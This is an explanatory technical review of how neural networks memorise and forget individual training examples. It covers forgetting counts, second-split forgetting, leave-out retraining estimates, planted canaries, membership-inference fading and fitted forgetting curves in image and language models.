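In the last row, the picture is "unforgettable", Toneva and colleagues' term for an example that the network learns at some point and gets right at every later check. In their 200-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, the program checked each picture about 200 times, so the count could not go much above 100, however often the network changed its answer between checks.

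Even so, the counts differed greatly between datasets. In the first three rows below, a picture counts as never forgotten only if it was unforgettable in all five runs with different random seeds. The last column gives the share of the training set that Toneva and colleagues could remove, starting with the least forgotten pictures, before a network trained from scratch on the rest became noticeably less accurate. For CIFAR-100, it gives the share they removed without reducing accuracy.

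| Dataset | Never forgotten | Removable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the same pixel shuffle for every digit | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 7.6% | 8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the 35% of pictures that the network forgot least often lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas removing pictures at random lowered it quickly. Removing a block of 5,000 pictures generally hurt accuracy more if the network had forgotten those pictures more often. The exception was the most forgotten pictures, whose removal did less damage, probably because some of them were outliers or had wrong labels. This fits the long-tail argument that odd but correctly labelled examples are worth fitting.

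The never-forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures show their subject plainly, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky. The most forgotten ones are ambiguous or unusual, such as a truck on a brown background. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten pictures all appear in the training set more than once under different labels. One is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "mouse" and "shrew". This is a clear case of interference, since each step that teaches the network one label raises the loss on the other. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the mislabelled pictures became the most forgotten, and none of them was among the never-forgotten.

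The ranking was fairly stable. The counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between two runs with different seeds, and the order settled after about 75 epochs. Many of the same pictures were unforgettable for both a much smaller convolutional network and ResNet-18, the network behind the main CIFAR-10 results. A third, larger network trained without the 30% of pictures that ResNet-18 forgot least still came close to its best accuracy.

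To find out how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues updated a copy of the network with shuffled versions of the real gradients. The copy forgot no picture more than twice. But the control is weak, because a network with random updates learns very little and so has little to forget.

An experiment that alternated training between two groups of 5,000 pictures, 20 epochs at a time, gives better evidence of the cause. One group held pictures the network had never forgotten, and the other held ones it had forgotten at least once. Training on the forgettable group barely reduced accuracy on the never-forgotten group, but training on the never-forgotten group greatly reduced accuracy on the forgettable one. So the network seems to remember a typical picture because training on other pictures keeps restoring what it needs to classify that picture, while remembering an unusual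 picture depends more on training on that same picture again.

### Training on one half, then on the other

A network may repeatedly forget a picture of a cat because its label is wrong, because few other cats look like that one, or because the picture is hard to make out. A forgetting count does not distinguish these cases. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), Maini, Garg and colleagues proposed a measure that partly distinguishes them. They split the training set at random into halves A and B, and trained a network on A until it classified every example in A correctly. Then they continued training on B alone and tested the network on A after every epoch.

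The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the first epoch of training on B from which the network always misclassifies it. If the results for an example over six epochs are 1 1 0 1 0 0, where 1 means correct, its forgetting time is 5. In ordinary training, the network sees each example again and can relearn it, which hides much of the forgetting. This design removes that effect because examples in A are not repeated during training on B.

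Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels. The network learned many of these pictures at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but forgot them much sooner after training switched from A to B. The table shows how well several measures detect wrong labels. Each score is the probability that a measure rates a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance. Learning time is the epoch from which the network predicts an example's given label for the rest of training on A.

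| Dataset | Forgetting events | Learning time | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting time combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in the given label during training on A was a slightly better single measure than second-split forgetting time, scoring 0.947.

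The low scores for forgetting events seem to conflict with the results of Toneva and colleagues, whose most forgotten pictures were the mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that their networks often learned wrong labels so late that they had little time left to forget them. They also trained for less time, stopping after at most 100 epochs, or sooner if the network had fitted everything. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and put examples that the network never learned at the top of their ranking.

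A theorem explains why mislabelled examples go first. It concerns a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1, and an input counts as correct when its score, the label times $w \cdot x$, is positive. Each input is the mean of its group plus Gaussian noise. A group's mean has the value $\mu$ in $k$ coordinates that no other group uses, and zero elsewhere. After $T$ steps on half A, the scores of one mislabelled and one rare example both start near $\log T$. During training on half B they become, leaving out small constants,

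$$\text{mislabelled: } \log T - k\mu^2 B_1 + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad \text{rare: } \log T + \text{noise}$$

where $B_1$ is the total weight that training on B has given to correctly labelled examples from the mislabelled example's own group. If $\log T$ is 5 and $k\mu^2$ is 20, the mislabelled example flips when $B_1$ passes 0.25, apart from noise. The rare example has no relatives in B, so nothing pushes it in a consistent direction.

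The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- Half A contains exactly one mislabelled example, from a large group, and one rare example. Half B contains neither kind.
- The inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples (at least on the order of $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ examples), and the groups' signals are strong relative to the noise.
- The loss is exponential and the learning rate is small enough.

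Under these conditions, there is with high probability a time when the classifier has forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training it forgets both, predicting the true label for the mislabelled example and doing no better than chance on the rare one.

The supplement to *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* reports an experiment on simulated data in which the mislabelled examples came from rare groups instead of large ones. The network forgot them about as slowly as it forgot rare examples with correct labels. This implies that the network forgets wrong labels quickly because similar examples in half B contradict them, as the interference account would predict.

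The evidence for slow forgetting of rare examples comes mostly from the theorem and simulated data. To test this on real pictures, Maini and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which some kinds of object had 500 pictures and others as few as about 30. The rarer kinds took longer to learn, but rarity was barely related to how long they took to be forgotten. This rules out rapid forgetting of rare pictures, but it doesn't show the slow forgetting that the theory predicts.

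The measure also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network can learn B without losing much of A if the rate is very low, while a very high rate may make training diverge, causing the network to lose almost everything. At ordinary rates, forgetting times from different seeds had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

### Fine-tuning and the forgetting curve

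In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly he forgot lists of nonsense syllables, and found that he forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested whether a network's record on individual pictures follows a similar curve. They used two networks already trained on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer DeiT-Small. They fine-tuned both (trained them further) on 1,428 retinal scans and, separately, on 5,094 photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch, they tested the network on the whole training set without random changes to the pictures.

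For each picture, they modelled the chance that the network still classifies it correctly $t$ epochs after first learning it as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. The curve did not fit, because only 0.1% to 0.8% of pictures followed the pattern it describes, in which the network forgets a picture and never relearns it. ResNet-18 never forgot roughly 55% of the pictures once it had learned them, and DeiT-Small never forgot roughly 76%. Almost all the rest switched back and forth between being classified correctly and incorrectly.

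An earlier version of the study, from April 2026, reported a fairly good fit, with $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.77 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a curve explains), but it scored every picture the network never forgot as a perfect fit. Among pictures with at least one forgetting event, the average $R^2$ was slightly below zero, meaning the fitted curve predicted a picture's record worse than the record's own average would. A power law and an exponential that levels off above zero did little better, since neither curve can go back up.

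Among pictures that the network sometimes forgot, one that it classified correctly had a 0.02 to 0.05 probability of being misclassified at the next epoch. One that it misclassified had a 0.47 to 0.70 probability of being classified correctly at the next epoch, so a lapse lasted about one and a half to two epochs on average. At those rates, the network would misclassify such a picture between 3% and 10% of the time.

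The revision also reversed the study's claim that the seed decides which pictures a network forgets. Daga and Ramu had based that claim on a near-zero correlation between runs, which they reported in April. However, they had matched pictures by their position in the training array, and each run had split the data differently, so they were mostly comparing unrelated pictures. Matching by filename gave rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.53 for the same runs, and ten further runs on a fixed split gave 0.37 to 0.59.

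These figures are still well below the 0.89 that Toneva and colleagues found, although the statistics differ. Fine-tuning also produces few forgetting events per picture, which makes any ranking noisier.

Which pictures were fragile depended partly on the architecture. On the retinal scans, the rank correlation of $\lambda$ was 0.45 between two ResNet-18 runs, 0.59 between two DeiT-Small runs, and 0.30 between the two architectures. On the birds, the corresponding correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. The gap remained when Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length. A picture's loss after the first five epochs, when only the final layer was being trained, correlated with its $\lambda$ in a different run at 0.29 to 0.43.

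Daga and Ramu then used their fragility score to adapt spaced repetition, which schedules reviews according to how quickly a person forgets each item. Their version showed the network fragile pictures more often. At the first setting, the most favoured picture was only 2.7 times as likely to come up as the least favoured, so the sampler hardly differed from uniform sampling. Raising the ratio to 28 did not improve accuracy either. They made 48 comparisons between uniform sampling and the alternatives, including samplers that favoured easy or hard pictures, and none showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. With three runs per method, however, they could only have detected differences of about four percentage points or more.

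The April version attributed this failure to unstable scores, but that explanation no longer held after the correction. The revised paper attributes it to the quick recoveries. If the network usually relearns a picture within an epoch or two anyway, extra repeats help little.

### When a flip is not a loss of information

Like the test for exact recall of text, a log of right and wrong answers can make a small change look sudden, and it can also miss a large one. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.48 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog", and an epoch later the two probabilities have swapped. The log records a forgetting event, although the loss has only risen from 0.73 to 0.76. For a second photograph, the probability of the correct label falls from 0.98 to 0.52, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.65. The log doesn't record this change because the correct label is still the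 most probable.

Some flips are larger. Toneva and colleagues measured how far the correct label's score fell below the top score at each forgetting event. The more often the network forgot a picture, the wider this margin tended to be (rank correlation −0.74 between the count and the signed margin). Small fluctuations therefore can't explain most forgetting events for the most forgotten pictures, though they could plausibly explain forgetting in pictures with only one or two events.

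Some flips may come from how the network is checked. ResNet-18 rescales its internal signals using averages that it collects during training, and at test time those averages lag behind the current weights. Daga and Ramu note that this could make its answers change from one epoch to the next and inflate its forgetting counts relative to DeiT-Small, which has no such lag. In their CIFAR-10 runs, Toneva and colleagues altered the training pictures at random, for instance by masking a patch, and logged the network's answers on the altered pictures. Some of the forgetting events they recorded may therefore only mean that the network was shown a harder version of the same picture.

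When a network misclassifies a picture it used to get right, then quickly gets it right again, it may have kept most of the information or learned the label afresh, since it trains on every picture in each epoch. One way to tell would be to withhold the picture once the network gets it wrong and see whether the network gets it right again without further training on it.

An unbroken row of 1s is also ambiguous. The picture may be an ordinary one, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, or an unusual one that the network has firmly memorised. The only way to find out is to train the network again without that picture.

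## Training again without the example

Comparing one training run that includes a picture with one that leaves it out does not reliably show what the picture contributed, because the starting weights and the order of the batches also change from run to run. Those changes alone can make a network get a borderline picture right in one run and wrong in the next. Researchers deal with this noise by averaging over many runs, by following many examples within one run, or by keeping two runs identical until one of them sees the example.

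### Leaving out random subsets

The definition of counterfactual memorisation calls for a separate set of runs for every example. Feldman and Zhang worked out the cost. An estimate with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ runs per example, so 50,000 pictures and a $\sigma$ of 0.1 would take five million runs. They cut this down by leaving out many examples at once and using every run for every example:

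1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, separate the networks that trained on it from those that did not.
4. Take the share of the first group that gives the example its label, and subtract the same share for the second group.

The table shows the results for three pictures across ten hypothetical training runs, each using seven pictures out of ten. "Right" means the network predicts the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong.

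| Run | Clear aeroplane | Odd-looking truck | Frog labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in, right | out, wrong | in, right |
| 2 | out, right | in, right | in, right |
| 3 | in, right | in, right | out, wrong |
| 4 | in, right | out, right | in, right |
| 5 | out, right | in, wrong | in, right |
| 6 | in, right | in, right | out, wrong |
| 7 | in, right | in, right | out, wrong |
| 8 | in, right | out, wrong | in, right |
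| 9 | out, right | in, right | in, right |
| 10 | in, right | in, right | in, right |
| Right when in | 7/7 | 6/7 | 7/7 |
| Right when out | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Memorisation | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The runs that left them out tell the aeroplane and the frog apart, which a log of forgetting events might not.

Feldman and Zhang set $m$ to $0.7n$, with 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. They prove that the expected squared error is at most

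$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the smaller of $m/n$ and $1 - m/n$, here 0.3. For 2,000 runs, this gives a typical error of at most 0.05, however many examples the dataset has.

The estimator measures what an example adds to a random 70% of the data, which is slightly different from what it adds to all the rest. Suppose a picture has one exact duplicate, and a network gets it right only after seeing at least one of the two copies. Leaving out one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, so its memorisation is 0. With random subsets, about 30% of the runs that leave out one copy also leave out the other, so the estimate is 0.3.

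### What memorised pictures are worth

About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had a memorisation estimate of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by about 2.6. The pictures with high estimates included unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. The mislabelled ones are unlikely to have helped accuracy, so the unusual ones probably helped more than the average for the group.

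Feldman's long-tail theory predicts that memorising one odd picture should help with a few similar test pictures. The same runs can be used to test this, because step 4 works equally well with a test picture in place of the training example. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 0.15. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test pictures in these pairs depended on a single training picture.

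They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the dataset. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence for the theory, but some of the benefit of memorising comes from how people collected the dataset. In the pairs with an influence above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and in most of those the pictures looked alike but came from different series.

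Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal representation of each picture, and retraining only the final layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 training pictures scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorisation happens before the final layer. The comparison can also easily fail with this method, because the representation had already been trained on every picture that the subsets left out.

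Full retraining takes a lot of computation. An ImageNet run took 100 epochs of about half an hour each on eight GPUs, so 2,000 runs would take roughly 100,000 hours on an eight-GPU machine.

### The same comparison for text

To study counterfactual memorisation in language models, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a random quarter of the collection's roughly 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. In all three collections, per-token accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on training documents than on validation documents.

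Tables, lists, text in capital letters and passages mixing several languages had the highest scores, around 0.6. A news report about a specific event scored 0.28, and stock-market pages written to a template scored below 0.04. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models trained on them never learned to predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that models could predict the text without training on it or that they couldn't learn it at all.

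Zhang and colleagues also computed scores at different points in training. On the news collection, about 59% of documents had scores that rose at every epoch examined, and no document's score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. Because the models saw each document repeatedly over 60 epochs, this result is only weak evidence of how long the effect of a single exposure lasts.

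They judged a single pair of models too noisy to be useful, and found that rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely only when each group had at least about 96 models. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, also states that one pair trained on different random halves of the data gives an estimate that is correct on average but is subject to all the randomness of the split and of training.

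The noise is worse when each text appears only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. To decide whether a model had trained on a text, they compared its loss on that text with the losses of 128 other models, some trained on the text and some not. When models trained for one epoch on an amount of data scaled to their size, this test had a 0.55 to 0.70 chance of ranking a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing. For one small model, training twice on half as much text raised that chance from 0.62 to 0.74. For many individual texts, the result could change with the random seed. Texts from late in training were easier to detect, which fits the idea that models partly forget earlier ones.

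### Memorisation profiles from a single run

Averages over many runs show what models trained with a given recipe tend to memorise, but a particular model may have memorised different examples. Lesci and colleagues wanted to estimate memorisation in existing models at every stage of their training. They used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how two groups change over time when only one receives a treatment.

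Here the treatment is training on a batch at step $g$, and the control group is a set of held-out texts. If $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average log-likelihood of a group at checkpoint $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

where $\infty$ marks the held-out texts. The first bracket contains both the effect of the batch and the model's general progress. The second contains only general progress. With made-up values per token:

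| | Just before step $g$ | At checkpoint $c$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch used at step $g$ | −2.90 | −2.60 | +0.30 |
| Held-out texts | −2.95 | −2.75 | +0.20 |
| Estimated memorisation | | | +0.10 |

Comparing the two groups only at checkpoint $c$ would give 0.15, because the batch was slightly easier from the start. Subtracting the earlier values also reduces noise if each text's before and after scores have a correlation above 0.5.

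The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends:** without training on the batch, its average score would have changed by as much as that of the held-out texts. This would fail if, for example, later training data overlapped more with the batch than with the held-out texts.
- **No anticipation:** a batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using the part of training in which each text appears once. Because the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated the batches between consecutive checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each group. The estimates for all groups at all later checkpoints make up what they call a memorisation profile.

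The models showed some memorisation of every group at the first checkpoint after training on it. Memorisation was stronger early in the run and rose and fell with the learning rate, which increased briefly and then declined. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was no longer detectable for many groups and was strongest for the most recent ones. The proposed explanation is that large training steps make a model memorise new text strongly but also forget old text, whereas the small steps near the end do less of both. This is plausible, but all the models used the same learning rate schedule, so the data cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of everything else that changes as a model improves.

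Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The 70-million-parameter model showed no persistent memorisation, and the memorisation profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data was fixed, but not when it grew with the model.

On average, the persistent effect stopped falling about 25,000 steps after the model trained on a group. Steady weight decay alone would not produce this plateau. However, the averages at long delays include only groups from early in the run, so a changing mix of groups may explain part of the plateau.

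### One row at step 200

A profile can show that a batch left a trace but not which text left it. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) followed individual passages by controlling almost everything else. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They used eight random seeds, with four runs per seed, and each seed fixed the starting weights and data order.

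The four runs were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. At that step, three of them had one row of the 256-row batch replaced. The new row contained 1,024 tokens, including a 194-token passage that differed between the runs:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training data
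- an invented account of a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, whose name never appears
- random keyboard characters.

The fourth run kept its original row and served as a twin. Speck and Shepard confirmed that all four runs had bit-for-bit identical weights at step 199. They also matched the two prose passages so that each changed the batch gradient by almost the same amount, about 2.2% of the gradient's length.

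Speck and Shepard compared the two prose runs with each other on each passage, because comparing a model with its twin would not isolate the effect of the passage. The twin's data also lacked the other 830 tokens of the inserted row. By the end of training, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats (the unit of loss used throughout) on a passage they had never been trained on.

Fifty steps after the insertion, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better in all eight seeds. The advantage was about 0.04 nats per token, which means roughly 4% more probability for each correct token. By the last step, they could no longer detect it:

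| Passage | Advantage after 50 steps | Advantage at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end | 95% interval at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 ($p = 0.25$) | 0.025 | −0.009 to 0.028 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 ($p = 0.71$) | 0.079 | −0.067 to 0.048 |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment with eight seeds would detect 80% of the time. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the reported averages and minimum detectable effects.

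The null result for the invented pianist is more informative than the one for the real drummer. If the pianist's advantage had stayed at 0.039, it would probably have shown up, so the model did lose much of what it had learned, although up to about 70% of the advantage could remain. For the drummer, the interval includes the original advantage of 0.044, so the result is compatible with both complete forgetting and no forgetting.

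The pianist result also gives a rough test of whether weight decay alone explains the forgetting. With the training settings used, decay alone would leave about 74% of a stored component at the end of training. If the advantage shrank in proportion, 0.029 nats would remain, which is just outside the interval. This is slight evidence that interference from other text caused some of the forgetting.

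These comparisons were exploratory. Before training any of the models, Speck and Shepard had registered a different question, about the geometry of the final weights.

### Far apart in weights, close in behaviour

Two trained networks can have very different weights and still behave alike. One way to compare them is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the furthest this loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two networks. A barrier near zero means both networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin.

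| | Model and its twin | Two different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between final weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier (nats) | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Changing one row moved the final weights almost half as far as changing the seed did, while the models stayed nearly in the same basin. The registered test compared the barriers for true and invented passages. They differed by 0.007 ($p = 0.51$), below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

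The distance does not measure what the model remembers. For the invented passage, the distance was 1.4 after 50 steps, when the memory was easy to detect, and 237 at the end, when the memory was no longer easy to detect. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. Most of the distance came from later training, which amplified a small initial difference.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, saw similar amplification in image classifiers. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a substantial barrier by the end. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Speck and Shepard intervened about 2% of the way through, so we would expect their low barrier if language models behave similarly.

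The two percentages are not quite comparable. Different seeds can produce networks that compute nearly the same thing with their internal units arranged differently. This inflates the distance between seeds, so 44% is a lower bound. The barrier between seeds can't get much higher in practice, because the loss at its peak, about 8.1 nats, is already close to the loss from guessing.

Amplification also limits how much noise identical twins can remove. They remove all noise from before the insertion, but the runs then drift apart in ways that depend on the seed. Pairing runs by seed barely reduced the noise in the barrier.

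The experiment took about 315 hours of running time, far less than the ImageNet study, but it tested only one pair of prose passages, in one small model, at one step. That step was also a poor one for lasting memory, because the learning rate was at its peak and 98% of training was still to come. Speck and Shepard suggest using any further runs to test new passages instead of new seeds, since both take the same computing time and only new passages would show whether the result holds for other text. Planting many passages in the same run and repeating some of them would take less computing time.

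## Passages planted in language-model training

To measure how long a model retains a passage, researchers need to know when the passage appeared in training, how many times, and whether the same words appeared elsewhere. This is hard to establish for ordinary web text, so it is easier to insert new passages into the training data at known steps and then test the checkpoints. Researchers can measure the loss on each passage, check for exact recall, or use an attack designed to distinguish inserted passages from similar ones they held back. One run can include thousands of passages, and the held-back ones act as controls, so the method needs far fewer runs than retraining without each example.

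### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted random strings, which they called canaries, in training data. One read "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the data helps a model predict those nine digits, so a model that assigns them an unusually high probability must have learned them from the canary.

Their exposure score measures that preference. The researchers list every number that could have filled the gap, order the list from most to least probable according to the model, and find the true number's rank:

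$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possibilities}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so if the true number ranks first, its exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or 29.9. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 19.9, and in the middle of the list it is 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need.

In a small network trained on financial news, the canary ranked first. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding would still not have produced the canary, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the canary began with a different digit. Exposure can therefore detect memorisation that an extraction test misses.

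Carlini and colleagues also kept the data in a fixed order, with the canary near the start of each epoch, and estimated its exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped after the batch containing the canary, then fluctuated and tended to fall until the canary appeared again. It reached 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. We would expect this pattern if training on other batches interferes with the memory and each repetition restores it.

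The number of copies needed for a model to memorise a canary varied widely. Four insertions were enough for a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to memorise one fully. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, 10,000 insertions among more than a billion sequences gave an exposure of only 10. Copy counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing the size of the dataset and the number of epochs.

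The score is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes in fine-tuning data and compares the likelihood of the true code with that of alternatives. This comparison detects small increases in the true code's likelihood even when the model never generates the code.

### A floor under forgetting?

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and measured how often each model ranked the correct token first. On Wikipedia articles, larger models generally needed fewer epochs to get 90% of the training tokens right, even at the same learning rate. They also got more of the training set right before their validation loss began to rise, so overfitting alone can't explain why they memorised faster.

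To test forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues inserted the whole validation set once, as a special batch, and then went back to the normal training data. Accuracy on the special batch fell quickly and then levelled off. They called the lowest accuracy the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. In the smallest model, the baseline hardly depended on whether they inserted the batch at epoch 14, 39 or 63.

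This baseline is weak evidence of lasting memory. A model predicts many validation tokens correctly without training on them, and a larger model predicts more. Without a control run, we cannot tell how much of the baseline comes from memory rather than general skill. In many of the experiments, the loss on the special batch also kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so forgetting had not stopped.

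Repeating the special batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about 0.01, whereas spacing the repeats out changed it by only about 0.001. This is weak evidence against the idea that spaced repeats preserve a memory better than consecutive ones, because both effects are small and the measure mixes memory with skill.

### Fading privacy attacks and the order of the data

Jagielski and colleagues instead measured forgetting by the success of privacy attacks, using two designs. In one, they included extra examples in the training data from the start and removed them at a chosen step. In the other, they added a single batch of extra examples at a chosen step.

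The experiment with the first design used a speech recogniser and 20 copies of each canary. In the first 10,000 steps after the canaries were removed, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which makes a canary about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was roughly 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. The experiment with the second design used a language model with 110 million weights and between 1 and 100 copies of each canary. Exposure returned to the level expected from guessing within 10,000 steps at every copy count.

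In image classifiers, pictures inserted ten times were easier to detect 20,000 training steps later than pictures inserted once were after 200. Pictures that were difficult for a fully trained network also stayed detectable for longer.

Jagielski and colleagues argue that this fading depends on the random order of the data. Someone who knows the full dataset and the exact batch order can rerun the training with and without an example, and see which result matches the real model. In a small test on pictures of clothing, this attack was still 97% accurate 95 epochs after the example appeared. The difference in the weights had never disappeared, but an ordinary attacker can't see it because they don't know the later batches, which move the weights unpredictably.

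They prove a version of this for a simple task, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution by gradient descent on random samples. Two runs start from the same point, but the first step uses an example $v$ in one run and $-v$ in the other. After $k$ more steps, a standard measure of how easily the two runs can be told apart (the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$) is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

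where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. Ten times as many steps make the bound ten times smaller, and an unusual $v$ makes it larger. A large dataset helps because thousands of steps of random data can pass before an example returns.

The one-exposure experiment with GPT-2 fits this account, since the twin models' weights ended far apart although the passage no longer had a detectable effect. But the account explains only why an observer can no longer detect an example's effect. Interference or weight decay is still needed to explain why the model's own loss on the example rises. Fading is also not guaranteed, since Jagielski and colleagues constructed a clustering problem in which one early outlier determines which of two solutions the algorithm settles on, and later data never reverse this.

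### A fitted law for forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed planted facts at every training step. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and resumed training OLMo models from three saved checkpoints. Each passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between repeats. They tracked the log-probability of a short phrase that completes a sentence from the passage.

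Each exposure raised the log-probability for a few dozen steps, because the optimiser's momentum spreads an update over time, and then it fell. The next exposure built on what was left. The researchers express what remains $t$ steps after the final peak as a fraction of the total gain:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the phrase. If $\ell$ was −8 before the first exposure, −5 at the peak and −6.2 some time later, then $R = 1.8/3 = 0.6$.

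They found that $R$ falls along a nearly straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$R(t) \approx a \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)$$

The constant $a$ is the fraction lost with each tenfold increase in time, and $\tau$ is the time at which nothing would be left. (The reported figures imply base-10 logarithms.) Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law would only approach zero, whereas this line crosses it at $\tau$.

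For word-for-word repeats in the 7-billion-parameter model's middle checkpoint, $a$ was 0.25 and $\tau$ was about 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps at 4.2 million tokens per step.

| Steps after the peak | Fraction of the gain left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0 |

The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the researchers trained for only about 1,500 steps after the final insertion. The curve could flatten before it reaches zero.

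Weight decay can't produce this curve. At this checkpoint's learning rate and a typical decay setting of 0.1, it would remove less than 4% of a stored component in 1,500 steps, while the fitted line shows a loss of about 70% of the gain. Interference from other text is the more likely cause.

The value of $a$ fell from 0.26 at the early checkpoint to 0.20 at the late one, which means the late model forgot more slowly. This may have been due to the learning rate, which had also fallen by almost two thirds, rather than to the model's maturity. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly.

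They also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, and $\tau$ fell by a factor of 37, to about 2.8 billion tokens. Most of that drop occurs because each step processes 16 times fewer tokens. Measured in steps, $\tau$ fell from about 25,000 to 11,000, a factor of a little over two.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn a fact that appears in training at intervals longer than $\tau$, because it loses what it gained from each appearance before the next. They suggest this is one reason models know little about obscure subjects. This is plausible, but it depends on the line continuing to zero, which they did not observe directly.

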